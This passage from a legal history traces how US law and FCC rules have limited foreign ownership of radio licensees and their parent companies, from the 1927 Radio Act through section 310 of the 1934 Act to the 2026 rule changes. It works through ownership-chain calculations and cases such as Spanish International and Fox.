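None of these accounts quotes testimony by the Navy or RCA recommending the charter's limits to Congress, which would be the best evidence. The CIA's *History of Legislation Prohibiting Aliens from Radio Broadcasting in the United States* (released 2004) apparently records that the Army and Navy opposed commercial broadcasting under alien control. That supports a military interest in the rule but doesn't connect the rule to RCA's charter. Young's letter of December 1921 shows that RCA had its own reason to want such a law.

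No known document shows that Congress took its limits from RCA. The claim is an inference from the shared fraction and the ban on foreign directors, and a common origin in the Navy's plans is at least as likely. Congress certainly did not write the whole law to suit RCA, because section 13 denied licenses to companies that federal courts found guilty of monopolizing radio through equipment sales or exclusive traffic arrangements.

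### Why one-fifth was a choice

A ban on foreign directors was not new. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Investment in the United States* (2013) notes that the laws creating the first and second Banks of the United States, in 1791 and 1816, barred aliens from election as directors. The ban is therefore weak evidence that Congress was following RCA.

The fraction is more informative, because Congress had recently used a different one. An amendment to the Federal Reserve Act, approved on 24 December 1919, ten weeks after RCA's incorporation, set rules for new companies that would do banking abroad (U.S. Congress, 1919). All their directors had to be US citizens, but citizens needed only a majority of the shares, so foreigners could own just under half.

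That law counted shares "held and owned" by citizens, regardless of who voted them. Shares held by an American company counted towards the required majority only if citizens owned the controlling interest in that company. Each bank had to keep a list of its shareholders and undergo an examination every year. In these respects the banking law was more thorough than the Radio Act, although its limit was looser.

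The Shipping Board had also used a majority test when it asked American Marconi for affidavits, so a lawmaker in 1927 could have pointed to one-half as the established figure in two fields with foreign business. RCA's charter is the only one of these earlier rules known to have used one-fifth, which makes it more plausible that the charter had some influence on the 1927 Act.

If foreigners hold 49 percent of the votes and all support the same candidates, they can choose the board whenever turnout is below 98 percent. Under RCA's one-fifth limit, they could do so only if turnout fell below 40 percent. That limit therefore gave much more protection, though 10 or 15 percent would have given even more. Neither BiPaolo nor Schwarting Rose's law journal note *Changing Frequencies* (1999) explains why Congress stopped at one-fifth.

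Later rules for aircraft and ships show some alternatives. As the Congressional Research Service described the law in 2013, a corporation counted as a US citizen for aircraft registration only if American citizens owned or controlled at least 75 percent of its votes and had actual control of it. Its president and two-thirds of its directors and other managing officers also had to be citizens. The basic rule for a corporation documenting a ship set no share limit, but its chief executive and chairman had to be citizens, and its foreign directors could number no more than a minority of those needed for a quorum.

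### Was the power to seize stations enough?

BiPaolo reports that in the debate before the Act passed, supporters wanted to close the loopholes in the 1912 law so that aliens could not use radio against the United States in wartime. Opponents replied that the government already had a greater power, the power to seize stations in time of war or peril.

Section 6 of the new Act broadened that power further by extending the 1912 Act's list of occasions to include threats of war, other national emergencies and the need to preserve American neutrality.

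The owner of a seized station was still entitled to fair payment. If the owner rejected the amount the President set, the government would immediately pay 75 percent of it, and the owner could sue for more than that. As before, every license had to include the government's right to take over the station.

This was a serious objection to the ownership limit. In wartime the President could remove any owner from a station, including a disloyal citizen, whereas section 12 excluded even harmless foreigners and did not cover disloyal citizens.

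Daniels had already replied in his letter of December 1916, which Marconi Service News printed. He wrote that the power to take over stations in wartime "will not suffice", because the government had to be running them before "the first hint of possible hostilities". Nally accepted that military needs should come first in war, but thought existing law gave the government enough supervision.

Daniels was arguing for government operation, but his point about timing also applies to ownership. A foreign owner could gather information from private messages for years before a President had any reason to intervene, and seizing the station would not recover that information. Section 6 partly addressed this concern by letting the President act on a threat of war, but someone still had to recognize the threat.

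According to Schwarting Rose, Congress worried more about messages at sea than about foreign influence on popular culture, and it wanted an effective way to seize stations under foreign influence if war came. In this account, lawmakers treated seizure and the ownership limit as complementary.

She and BiPaolo both rely on Sidak's research for the debate. In *Foreign Investment in American Telecommunications*, Sidak (1997) opposed the limits, arguing that they kept prices higher for American consumers and doubting that they had ever served national security. But he also concluded, in a passage BiPaolo quotes, that Congress believed the security interests were strong enough to need "heightened safeguards".

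The safeguard left an obvious gap in protection against peacetime spying because Congress did not require transmitter operators to be citizens. Operators needed a separate license from the Secretary of Commerce, who set the qualifications. Unless the Secretary required citizenship, an alien who could not serve on a radio company's board could still take a job sending and receiving its messages.

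## Reaching the parent company: section 310 of the Communications Act of 1934

The Radio Act of 1927 limited foreign votes in the company that held a station license, but not in that company's parent. A foreign firm could therefore control an American station through an American parent company. Congress extended the limits to parent companies in section 310 of the Communications Act of 1934, but made them looser than those for licensees.

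### The gap in the 1927 wording

Suppose Thames Telegraph, the London firm, owns every share of a Delaware corporation, which owns all 1,000 shares of Harbor Wireless. Harbor runs the station, and its officers and directors are all US citizens. Section 12 of the 1927 Act would have treated the three companies as follows.

| Company | Who can vote its stock | Position under section 12 |
|---|---|---|
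| Thames Telegraph | British shareholders | Ineligible for a license, but does not need one |
| Delaware corporation | Thames | Ineligible for a license, but does not need one |
| Harbor Wireless | The Delaware corporation | Eligible |

Thames picks the Delaware corporation's board, and that board picks Harbor's. Yet foreigners cannot vote any of Harbor's stock, because the Delaware corporation is neither an alien nor a company organized under foreign law.

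Officials could have tried to close the gap themselves by relying on the word "representative". Section 12 counted stock that the representatives of aliens could vote, and the Delaware corporation votes as Thames instructs. But the clause mentioned only the representatives of aliens and of foreign governments, and listed foreign companies separately, so officials would have had to treat Thames itself as an alien. They would also have needed a way to tell when a parent company was acting for its foreign shareholders. That is easy if Thames owns the whole parent, but much harder if Thames owns 30 percent and thousands of Americans own the rest.

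A later case, *Noe v. Federal Communications*, concerned Loyola University in New Orleans, whose head owed his position in his religious order to the order's Superior General, a Belgian living in Rome. The court concluded from the legislative history that section 310 was aimed at alien control of communications facilities and did not disqualify Loyola, so being chosen by a foreigner was apparently not enough to make someone the foreigner's representative.

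### Senator Dill's bill

The parent company Congress had in mind was the International Telephone and Telegraph Corporation (ITT), an American corporation with telephone and telegraph businesses around the world. ITT controlled Mackay Radio, a competitor of RCA that sent telegrams by radio within the United States, across both oceans and to ships.

Early in 1934 Senator Clarence Dill, who had helped write the 1927 Act, introduced a bill to put telephones, telegraphs and radio under a new Federal Communications Commission. The Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce's *Federal Communications Commission* (1934), the record of its March hearings, contains the bill, S. 2910, and the testimony about it.

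Dill's bill set the same limits for licensees and their parent companies. Neither could have an alien officer, a board that was more than one-fifth alien, or stock of which more than one-fifth "may be owned or voted" by foreigners. A licensee would lose its eligibility if its parent broke any of these limits.

The bill also defined a parent broadly, presuming that anyone with 15 percent of a company's stock controlled it unless evidence showed otherwise. British Marconi, which held an estimated 18 percent of American Marconi, would have counted as a parent under this test.

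S. 2910 was weaker than the existing law in one respect. It would have let aliens fill a fifth of the seats on a licensee's board, while the 1927 Act allowed them none.

Dill said that his committee and ITT had been discussing a limit on foreign ownership of parent companies for three or four years, and that both houses had passed a version of it the previous year in a bill that the President never signed. According to Dill, ITT had accepted that version, which covered stock that foreigners could vote but not stock they merely owned.

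### Why ITT objected

Colonel Sosthenes Behn, ITT's president, testified on 14 March. He accepted a limit for the operating companies, because ITT owned all their shares and could easily rewrite their certificates and by-laws. ITT's own 6.6 million shares traded on exchanges, and investors throughout the world held them.

As far as the company could tell, about 617,000 of those shares, or 9.35 percent, were in foreign hands. That figure included shares held in Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands, and by Americans living abroad. Foreigners would have needed roughly 703,000 more to exceed one-fifth. By its own figures, ITT would therefore have met section 12's stock limit if the limit had applied to it in 1934.

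Behn worried that ITT could neither prove this nor ensure that it stayed true. Its register might list a John Smith of Central Park West in New York, who was presumably American but could easily be a foreign citizen. Certificates also changed hands for long periods without anyone registering the transfers. These difficulties applied to Behn's own figure too, and elsewhere in his testimony he called ITT "practically 99 percent" American-owned.

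Behn also objected to the words "may be" in Dill's wording. ITT's certificates didn't restrict who could buy or vote the shares, so foreigners could in principle own all of them. Behn said the bill set a test "based on possibility" and that ITT would have to call in all its shares and issue new ones to comply. He thought the American Telephone and Telegraph Company had the same problem. RCA, ITT's main radio competitor, would have avoided this expense because its charter had provided for special foreign share certificates from the start.

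Behn called the penalty confiscation and warned that it invited abuse. A group might buy ITT stock and then claim that more than 20 percent had passed to foreigners, which would automatically cancel every license ITT's subsidiaries held.

Behn's remaining objection was that if the United States restricted foreign shareholders in its communications companies, other governments could do the same to ITT's subsidiaries abroad. Dill replied that most foreign governments owned their systems anyway, but Behn pointed to the merged British cable and wireless company, which was privately owned. He said it limited foreign shareholding to 25 percent and had Marconi, an Italian, on its board.

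ITT also had commercial reasons to want foreign shareholders. After it bought a British-owned telephone company in Argentina, ITT welcomed the prospect of more than 1,300 new British shareholders in its annual report for 1928.

Senator Wallace White, the other main author of the 1927 bill, called Dill's parent-company clause "nationalism run wild". Like Behn, Senator William Dieterich wanted to leave the question to the new commission. Dill was impatient with both senators and called the holding company "a device set up to dodge the law". He added that President Roosevelt was personally interested in the clause.

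### Two compromises in the hearing room

Dill's questioning of Behn produced two ideas that reappeared in the final law.

One proposal, from Dill, was to add the words "as of record", so that a company would be responsible only for the owners listed on its register. He also suggested a test of who voted the shares. White objected that the owner of record might be in one place and the real owner in another, so the change would not solve the problem. Dill didn't dispute this, but said the government could not set up a "secret service system to follow down every ownership of stock".

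The other was a higher limit for parent companies. After Dill pressed him several times for a number, Behn said that 20 to 25 percent would be acceptable if lawyers could find a workable form. He preferred 25 percent because the British used it, and thought 75 and 25 "a rather fair figure".

This is better evidence for the origin of the one-fourth limit than any known for the one-fifth limit. Behn proposed a round number that had a foreign precedent and was well above ITT's foreign shareholding at the time. He did not calculate how many votes foreigners would need to control a widely held company.

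### What the Navy wanted

Captain Stanford Hooper, who had helped stop the alternator sale in 1919 and was now Director of Naval Communications, testified the next day. He told the committee that ITT had "circumvented the intent of the law" by holding its radio business through a subsidiary. He argued that a parent company dominated everything its subsidiary did.

Hooper described the 1927 limits as Congress's substitute for the government ownership that the Navy had requested after the war. He also put into the record a 1932 letter in which the Secretary of the Navy wrote that the Radio Act had come about because of foreign control of the cables and wartime spying and propaganda through foreign-owned radio stations. These statements support Zajácz's view that the Act's ownership rules were part of a Navy strategy. But the Navy made these statements years after the Act, when it had an interest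 in presenting the limits as a bargain that Congress should enforce.

By 1934 the Navy was worried that foreign directors could learn its secrets. It intended to use commercial stations in wartime and wanted to train the companies in advance, which meant showing them parts of its war plans, codes, secret call signs and methods of deceiving an enemy by radio. According to Hooper, a foreign director of a communications company or its parent could demand any information the company's president had. The Secretary wrote in his letter that the Navy could not share confidential plans with a board that included "even one foreigner".

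Hooper also distrusted ITT's managers abroad. He argued that they would be judged by their profits and could not do well by opposing their own governments. He quoted a 1931 statement by Behn that ITT was "truly international" and that several of its senior officials and most of its junior ones were not Americans.

It is unclear whether ITT had any alien directors at the time. Hooper warned that ITT might add "other" foreigners to the board, which implies that it already had some. But he later asked only that its directors and officers "remain" US citizens.

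The Joint Board, a committee of Army and Navy leaders, had recommended stricter rules in January. It wanted every director of a communications company or its parent to be a citizen. Foreigners could have owned up to a fifth of the stock, but without voting rights. The rules would have exempted subsidiaries that operated wholly abroad, so ITT could have kept foreign directors on the boards of those subsidiaries.

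Hooper asked for less than this, because the Navy supported the bill and expected another chance to amend it the following year. His main request was to restore the ban on alien directors at licensees. He also asked Congress to include national defense among the purposes of the law.

Senator Hamilton Kean doubted that any of this addressed the real danger. He said the large companies operated in the open, while a traitor would use a small, secret station. He asked what the Navy was doing to find such stations. Hooper answered that the Army was responsible for them within the United States, and that the Navy's plans covered which stations to take over or close in wartime. Kean had identified a real limitation, since an ownership cap enforced through licenses can't affect someone who transmits without one. But his objection did not address Hooper's concern about whether the Navy could trust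 the companies it needed to work with.

Near the end of his testimony, Hooper quoted an RCA bulletin that advertised the charter's requirements for American directors and 80 percent American voting stock. The Navy had therefore presented RCA's charter to Congress as an example by 1934, but this was seven years after the one-fifth limit became law.

### What Congress enacted

Dill's subcommittee replaced S. 2910 with a new bill, S. 3285, in early April. The National Association of Broadcasters' *NAB Reports* (1934) objected, as Behn and Dieterich had, that the bill still made new rules before the commission had investigated the industry. The Senate committee issued its report, *Communications act of 1934, report to accompany S. 3285* (Dill, 1934), on 19 April. Representative Sam Rayburn's original House bill did not revise the Radio Act, so the new ownership rules began in the Senate.

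Negotiators from the House and Senate then agreed on a single text, and Rayburn submitted their report on 8 June (Rayburn 1934, *Communications act of 1934, conference report to accompany S. 3285*). Roosevelt signed the law on 19 June. In section 1 of *The Communications Act of 1934*, Congress listed "the national defense" among the law's purposes, as Hooper had asked.

Section 310(a) kept the bans on licenses for aliens, foreign governments, representatives of either, and foreign corporations. It then set separate rules for licensees and their parent companies.

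| | Radio Act, 1927 | S. 2910, March 1934 | Section 310, June 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee's officers and directors | No aliens | No alien officers; up to one-fifth of directors | No aliens |
| Foreign stock in licensee | Up to one-fifth | Up to one-fifth | Up to one-fifth |
| Parent's officers and directors | No rule | No alien officers; up to one-fifth of directors | No alien officers; up to one-fourth of directors |
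| Foreign stock in parent | No rule | Up to one-fifth | Up to one-fourth |
| If the parent exceeds a limit | No effect | Licensee ineligible | Licensee ineligible only if the commission makes a public-interest finding |

The rules for licensees were absolute, as in 1927, but those for parents applied only if the commission found that "the public interest will be served by the refusal or the revocation" of the license. If foreigners own 60 percent of Harbor's Delaware parent, the wording of the Act lets Harbor keep its license unless the commission finds that revoking it would serve the public interest.

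This removed the danger of automatic cancellation that Behn had raised, because someone who bought ITT stock to push the company over the limit would still have to persuade the commission that revoking the licenses was in the public interest. It also made the parent limit a much weaker guarantee. The Navy wanted to know in advance that no parent would come under foreign influence, but Congress only let the commission act if it saw a reason to.

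Congress also gave existing parent companies time to adjust. The limit on a parent's foreign stock applied only to shares that foreigners owned or voted after 1 June 1935, almost a year after Roosevelt signed the Act. The delay did not cover the rules on the parent's officers and directors, presumably because a company can replace a director faster than it can find new owners for its shares.

The Act banned alien directors at licensees, as the Navy had wanted, but not at their parent companies. A parent with a board of twelve could have three alien directors without the commission having to consider the matter. By the standard in the Secretary's 1932 letter, the Navy still could not share its plans with that board.

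The higher stock limit also made it easier for foreigners to control a parent. Foreigners who hold a quarter of the votes and vote together have a majority whenever turnout falls below 50 percent. Under the one-fifth limit, turnout would have to fall below 40 percent. Low turnout is more likely in a parent with thousands of small shareholders than in a subsidiary with one or two large ones, so Congress set the looser limit where a minority was more likely to gain control.

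Under section 310(b), the commission now had to approve any transfer of control of a company that held a license, as well as any transfer of the license itself. If Thames wanted to buy Harbor's American parent, it would need the commission's written consent, and the commission could consider who Thames was and what it planned to do.

### Which parents the limit reached

The parent limit applied to any corporation that "directly or indirectly controlled" the licensee, so it could cover a parent's parent. In the original chain, it would have applied to both the Delaware corporation and Thames. But Congress dropped S. 2910's 15 percent presumption and did not define control, so the commission had to decide when a shareholder had control.

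If the Delaware corporation owned 300 of Harbor's shares and a Boston family owned the other 700, the Delaware corporation would not control Harbor, so the parent limit would not apply. The licensee limit might not apply either, because an American corporation would be the owner of record of the 300 shares. Thames could hold 30 percent of Harbor in this way unless the commission treated the Delaware corporation as a representative. If Thames held the same shares in its own name, Harbor would be ineligible.

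The parent limit also applied only to corporations. An alien who personally owned 200 of Harbor's shares and controlled the company because few other shareholders voted would not make Harbor ineligible.

### From "may be voted" to "owned of record or voted"

The 1927 Act counted stock that "may be voted" by foreigners, while the 1934 Act counted stock "owned of record or voted" by them, in both licensees and parent companies. The new wording combined Dill's two suggestions to Behn.

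Companies no longer had to worry about who might later buy or vote their shares. ITT could keep its unrestricted certificates as long as foreigners did not actually hold or vote too many shares. If the Boston family let Thames vote the family's 300 Harbor shares in return for a loan, those shares would arguably count toward the cap only once Thames voted them.

Non-voting shares now counted too. If Harbor sold 1,000 new non-voting shares to investors in London, doubling its total to 2,000, foreigners would be the registered owners of half its capital stock, and Harbor could no longer hold a license.

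Shares held in brokers' names remained a problem, as White had warned. If nobody votes the 100 Harbor shares that the New York broker holds for a client in Paris, they don't count as foreign under either test, although the client still receives the dividends.

### How two limits allow a 40 percent share

Section 310 tested each company separately, so foreigners could own much more of a station's business than either limit suggests. Suppose they own 200 of Harbor's 1,000 shares, or 20 percent, and 25 percent of its Delaware parent, which owns the other 800. Neither company is over its limit, because the Act excludes Harbor only if foreigners own more than one-fifth of it or more than one-fourth of its parent. Counting their share of the parent's holding, foreigners own 40 percent of Harbor.

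If Harbor pays out $10,000 in dividends, its foreign shareholders receive $2,000 directly. The parent receives $8,000 and, if it passes all of this on, pays a quarter of it to its own foreign shareholders, which is another $2,000. Foreigners therefore receive $4,000, or 40 percent of Harbor's profits:

20% + (80% × 25%) = 40%

Adding another American company to the chain increases the foreign share. Suppose the remaining 75 percent of the Delaware parent belongs to a New York corporation, and foreigners own 25 percent of that corporation too. They receive $1,500 of the $6,000 that reaches it, which brings their total to $5,500. More than half of Harbor's profits then go to foreigners, although every company in the chain is within its limit. With *n* parent companies in the chain, the largest foreign share the limits allow is 1 − 0.8 × 0.75ⁿ.

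The foreigners' 40 percent share of Harbor's profits doesn't determine how many of its votes they control. In the example with one parent, Americans own three-quarters of the parent, which has 80 percent of Harbor's votes. If all the parent's shareholders vote, the Americans can choose its board and, through it, Harbor's. But if turnout at the parent's annual meeting falls below 50 percent, foreigners who vote together can choose the parent's board. They then control all 1,000 of Harbor's votes, 800 through that board and 200 directly.

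## Counting foreign shares and enforcing the limit since 1934

The 1934 Act limited foreign shareholdings in licensees and their parent companies. Congress did not explain how to add up holdings owned through several companies, or how a company should identify its shareholders. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to work out both.

Under section 310, a station whose parent exceeds the limit keeps its license unless the commission finds that revoking it would serve the public interest. The commission's rules now require the licensee to act first, by getting approval before its parent exceeds the limit.

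### The two limits today

Congress has never changed the fractions. In its summary of section 310, the FCC describes a 20 percent limit on foreign ownership of a licensee and a 25 percent "benchmark" for an American company that controls one. The rules, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, apply the benchmark separately to votes and equity, so a licensee needs approval if foreigners will hold more than 25 percent of either. Equity is a claim on a company's profits and on whatever remains if it closes.

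To get approval, the licensee petitions for a declaratory ruling, which is an agency's formal statement of how the law applies to particular facts. The commission can approve foreign ownership of up to 100 percent of the parent.

The commission has less freedom with the 20 percent limit. Since 2012 it has let common carriers, such as telephone companies, ask to exceed that limit if foreigners hold the extra shares through American companies that do not control the licensee. It does so under a power to refrain from enforcing parts of the Act against common carriers, and that power does not cover broadcasters.

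If Harbor Wireless is a broadcaster, Thames Telegraph therefore cannot own 21 percent of it directly, even if the commission would approve. But with the commission's approval, Thames can own all of a Delaware corporation that owns all of Harbor. For an investor with approval, the stricter limit on direct ownership affects only where in the chain it holds its shares.

### Tracing a chain

A licensee starts by identifying its controlling US parent. The commission most recently defined this parent, in the Federal Register (2026), as the first American company above the licensee that controls it and does not itself hold a license subject to section 310(b). Some petitioners had measured foreign ownership at the wrong company, one further up the chain where foreigners first owned shares directly.

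The licensee then works out how much of that parent each foreign investor holds. Under the FCC's *How to calculate indirect equity and voting interests* (2020), it calculates equity by multiplying the percentages at every link in the ownership chain. It calculates votes in corporations the same way, except that a link counts as 100 percent if it is 50 percent or more or carries actual control.

Suppose a Delaware corporation owns all of Harbor, a New York corporation owns 60 percent of the Delaware corporation, and Thames owns 30 percent of the New York corporation. Americans own all the other shares. Thames's holdings in the Delaware corporation, Harbor's controlling US parent, are:

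Equity: 30% × 60% = 18%

Votes: 30% × 100% = 30%

Harbor needs approval because the 30 percent voting share exceeds the benchmark, even though the 18 percent equity share does not. The figures differ because the New York corporation can outvote everyone else in the Delaware corporation but receives only 60 percent of the profits. Its own shareholders' influence over Harbor's parent is therefore undiluted, while their share of the profits is reduced.

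The result can change sharply with the size of the New York corporation's stake. Thames owns 30 percent of the New York corporation in every row below.

| New York corporation's stake in Delaware corporation | Thames's equity | Thames's votes |
|---|---:|---:|
| 40 percent, without control | 12% | 12% |
| 49 percent, without control | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| 50 percent | 15% | 30% |
| 60 percent | 18% | 30% |
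| 40 percent, with actual control | 12% | 30% |

The last row depends on a judgment about who actually controls the Delaware corporation. A 40 percent shareholder may control a company if the other shareholders rarely vote, and the calculation is correct only if it takes that control into account.

These rules close a gap in the 1934 limits, which let foreigners receive more than half of Harbor's profits by holding 20 percent of it directly and 25 percent of each of two parent companies. The lower parent must now also count the foreign shares in the upper one. If foreigners own 25 percent of the Delaware corporation directly and 25 percent of a New York corporation that owns the rest, they hold 43.75 percent of the Delaware corporation's equity and 50 percent of its votes, so Harbor needs approval.

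Foreigners can still own 40 percent of Harbor without approval if they use both limits in full, because holdings through a controlling parent do not count toward the 20 percent limit. Adding more companies to the chain no longer increases the total share they can own.

The rules also cover American companies that own part of a licensee without controlling it. If Thames owns a Delaware corporation that holds 300 of Harbor's 1,000 shares and a Boston family owns the other 700, Thames's 30 percent now counts toward the 20 percent limit. Harbor would be ineligible as a broadcaster, but it could ask for approval as a common carrier.

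A different rule applies to partnerships, which include many investment funds. Suppose such a fund owns 40 percent of the New York corporation in the first example, and a London investor supplied 3 percent of the fund's capital. The investor's equity in Harbor's parent is 0.72 percent (3% × 40% × 60%). If the partnership agreement keeps the investor out of the fund's business decisions in the way the commission requires, the investor has 1.2 percent of the votes. Otherwise the commission attributes the fund's whole 40 percent to the investor, which is enough to put Harbor over the benchmark.

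### Shareholders the company cannot see

In 1934 Sosthenes Behn complained that ITT could not tell whether a John Smith on its register was an American. The problem has grown. The commission noted in a rule published in the Federal Register (2016) that in 1934 intermediaries held only about 10 percent of shares in US markets on someone else's behalf. By a more recent estimate, they hold at least 85 percent. A publicly traded company's register now lists mostly banks and brokers.

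From the early 1970s, the commission's staff advised public companies to survey a sample of their shareholders and to apply presumptions about the citizenship of those they could not identify. A company using this method could still be unable to show that it complied. When the internet music company Pandora tried to buy an FM station in South Dakota, it could not establish that foreigners owned less than a quarter of its shares. It had to ask for permission to exceed that benchmark without knowing whether it already did, and the commission granted it in May 2015.

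The 2016 rule ended the need for surveys. A public company now counts the foreign shareholders it knows about, or reasonably should know about, in the ordinary course of business. Securities law helps because it generally requires investors to report holdings of more than 5 percent of a public company's voting shares.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Contents of petitions for declaratory ruling under section 310(b)* (2024) opens with an example of a parent company with 100 shares. After a proper search, the company identifies one foreigner with six shares and another with four. It reports 10 percent foreign ownership and complies with the limit.

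The other 90 shares count as American, whoever owns them. If foreigners with small holdings own 30 of those shares, true foreign ownership is 40 percent, but the official figure is still 10 percent.

The commission accepted this risk because it thought shareholders with 5 percent or less, and institutional investors with 10 percent or less, could not usually influence a public company. This is reasonable if the aim is to prevent foreign control, since a few large shareholders can direct a company more easily than thousands of small ones. But it differs from the test Congress wrote in 1927, under which Harbor would have lost its license if ten unconnected foreigners had each owned 3 percent, while a public company now might count none of them.

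### Asking for a ruling

In its petition, a company must estimate its parent's total foreign equity and votes, explain the calculation, and include a diagram of the ownership chain. Common carriers must name every investor, American or foreign, with at least 10 percent of the parent. Broadcasters instead name the investors whom the commission already treats as owners under its broadcasting rules.

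The licensee must also show that approval would serve the public interest, so in practice the procedure has moved the burden of proof from the commission to the licensee.

A foreign investor generally needs approval by name to hold more than 5 percent of the parent's equity or votes, or more than 10 percent if it does not intend to influence control. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, a foreign mutual fund with 6 percent of a company listed in New York doesn't need named approval if it qualifies as a passive investor. Investors who have agreed to act together count as one.

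The commission invites public comment, consults the executive branch about security, and then makes its own decision. It can approve later purchases in advance. A named investor can get permission to hold up to 49.99 percent without control, or up to 100 percent with control. The commission can also approve 100 percent total foreign ownership by investors the company has not yet identified, although any new investor above the threshold for named approval will require another petition.

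Behn had feared that share sales beyond ITT's control would automatically cancel its subsidiaries' licenses. Now, a company that goes over the benchmark because of events it could not control or reasonably foresee can file a remedial petition with the commission. The commission does not expect to punish a company that meets the conditions, but it may still reject the foreign investment.

### Spanish International: within the limit, under foreign control

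The Spanish International case showed that a company could stay within the limit and still be under foreign control. Spanish International Communications Corporation owned a group of Spanish-language television stations in the United States. The Azcárraga family, which controlled the Mexican broadcaster Televisa, held 20 percent of the corporation's stock, exactly the limit for a licensee, and American citizens held the rest.

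The family's interests also owned 75 percent of a separate company, the Spanish International Network. The network supplied the stations with programs, many of them from Televisa, and sold their national advertising. It held no station licenses, so section 310 did not limit its foreign ownership. René Anselmo, an American citizen, owned the other 25 percent of the network and was president of both companies.

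Competitors complained to the commission, which ordered a hearing. In January 1986 John H. Conlin, an administrative law judge at the commission, refused to renew the stations' licenses. He found that foreigners controlled the stations in fact, through the Azcárragas' ties to the American owners and the stations' dependence on the network.

No change to the counting rules would have exposed this. The family held 20 percent of both the votes and the equity, and a 15 percent limit would have forced it to sell some shares without affecting the network. As with American Marconi and its British parent, the important connections were contracts and business relationships that a share register would not show.

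While the decision was under appeal within the commission, the owners agreed to sell the stations to Hallmark Cards and an investment partner for $301.5 million. The commission approved the sale, so the owners did not lose the stations' value. The Azcárragas' fifth of the price would have been about $60 million before debts and taxes. The case ended the family's control of the licenses, but only after the stations had operated for many years and the commission had looked beyond the ownership percentages.

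### Fox: 24 percent of the votes, 99 percent of the equity

Fox had the opposite problem, because a US citizen held most of the votes but a foreign company had supplied almost all the money. Rupert Murdoch, born in Australia, became a US citizen in 1985 while buying a group of American television stations. News Corporation, the Australian company he led, financed the purchase.

The stations' parent company issued two classes of stock. Murdoch's side held preferred shares with 76 percent of the votes, while News Corporation held common shares with the other 24 percent. Measured by votes, foreign ownership was just below the benchmark, but News Corporation had contributed more than 99 percent of the parent's equity.

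The NAACP, a civil rights organization, challenged Fox's compliance in the 1990s. Fox argued that the commission should count shares, of which News Corporation held only 24 percent. In May 1995 the commission decided that it also had to consider how much of the company's capital those shares represented. By that measure, Fox was far over the benchmark.

Counting shares alone is unreliable. Suppose Harbor sells 760 shares to an American for $1 each and 240 shares to Thames for $1,000 each. Thames holds 24 percent of the shares but has supplied $240,000 of the $240,760 invested, or 99.7 percent. A company could meet almost any limit on the percentage of shares held by foreigners by selling enough cheap ones to a citizen.

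The commission concluded that Fox had not deceived it in 1985. It let Fox either reorganize or argue that its existing structure served the public interest. Fox made the argument, and in July 1995 the commission allowed the structure to remain. In Fox's favor, the commission considered that Murdoch, who controlled the company, was a U.S. citizen, and that reorganizing would be costly ten years after it had approved the purchase.

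Fox kept its licenses because the foreign money was in the parent company. If News Corporation had held the same equity in the licensee, the commission would have had no power to approve it. The outcome was defensible if section 310 was meant to keep control in American hands, but less so if Congress was also worried about foreign money, because a shareholder who supplies 99 percent of a company's capital can have great influence even with a minority of the votes.

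### How the limits loosened, 1974 to 2017

Congress narrowed section 310 in 1974. Foreign governments still could not hold any station license, but the limits on other foreigners now applied only to broadcasters, common carriers and certain aeronautical stations. A foreign-owned business could therefore hold a license for the radios it used in its own work. In 1927, Congress had applied the ownership rules even to amateur sets.

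Later changes mostly concerned trade. Behn had warned in 1934 that other governments might retaliate against American limits. In November 1995 the commission tried to use its discretion over parent companies to open foreign markets. When a foreign investor wanted to own more than 25 percent of a common carrier's parent, the commission would ask whether American companies had "effective competitive opportunities" in the investor's home market. It did not apply this reciprocity test to broadcasters.

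In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress repealed the limits on foreign officers and directors of licensees and their parent companies. The Navy had fought for those limits in 1934. A company could now fill its whole board with foreigners, as long as this did not give them control that required the commission's approval.

In February 1997, the governments of 69 countries agreed through the World Trade Organization (WTO) to open their telecommunications markets. That November, the commission dropped the reciprocity test for investors from WTO countries. It began to presume that their investments in the parent companies of common carriers did not threaten competition, though it could still refuse approval on other grounds, such as security.

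Broadcasters waited longer for similar treatment. In 2013 the FCC wrote detailed rules for approving foreign investment in common carriers, but the rules did not cover broadcasters. Congress had given the FCC the same discretion over both, but the agency had been much less willing to use it for broadcasters, which choose what the public sees and hears.

In a declaratory ruling that November, the commission said it would consider applications from broadcasters case by case. The FCC's *Protecting Our Communications Networks by Promoting Transparency Regarding Foreign Adversary Control* (2026) quotes the ruling as saying the statutory limits were meant to "thwart the airing of foreign propaganda". The commission kept this rationale but accepted that some foreign owners did not pose that danger.

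The 2016 rule gave broadcasters much the same petition procedure as common carriers had. In January 2017 the commission let foreigners own up to 49 percent of the parent of Univision, the network that had grown out of Spanish International. Televisa was among the investors. The next month the commission approved complete foreign ownership of a broadcaster for the first time, allowing two Australian citizens to own all of a group of small-market radio stations.

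Congress had narrowed the range of licenses covered and removed the rules on directors, but the commission turned the 25 percent limit into a threshold for review. It could do this because Congress had made that limit depend on a public-interest finding in 1934. The 20 percent limit has no public-interest exception and still binds broadcasters.

### Codifying the review in 2026

The commission adopted two orders on foreign ownership on 29 January 2026. One mostly put existing practice into the rules for section 310(b). It defined the controlling US parent, required petitioners to name the trustees of any trust with a large enough holding, and confirmed that foreign investors do not have to live in the United States.

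The order also clarified that a partner in an investment fund might count as holding 50 percent or more of the votes without being able to decide anything. The commission will not treat that figure as proof of control, and such an investor can get advance approval only up to 49.99 percent.

Private companies became eligible to file remedial petitions, which only public companies could file before. They had told the commission that they also had trouble tracking changes in the funds that invested in them. The National Association of Broadcasters supported this change but objected to submitting full information about foreign investors the commission had already approved. The commission replied in the Federal Register that it needed a complete picture and that companies could reuse their earlier filings.

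Many noncommercial stations have no shareholders, so the commission divides the votes equally among the members of the governing board, unless the station's bylaws divide them differently. On a board of five, each member has 20 percent, the most that foreigners may hold. On a board of four, each has 25 percent, so a single foreign member would put the licensee over the limit, which the commission cannot waive for broadcasters. Congress repealed the ban on foreign directors in 1996, but the ownership limit can still keep them off the board of a small noncommercial station.

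These rules took effect on 11 May 2026, as the FCC's *Office of International Affairs Announces Effective Date of Updated Foreign Ownership Rules* (2026) confirmed. On 19 May the commission's Media Bureau added guidelines for handling a broadcaster's other applications while a remedial petition is pending, according to the legal note *FCC Media Bureau Provides Guidelines for Processing of Broadcast Applications* (2026). The commission had told the bureau to let routine applications proceed but examine license renewals and sales more closely.

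### Attestations about foreign adversaries

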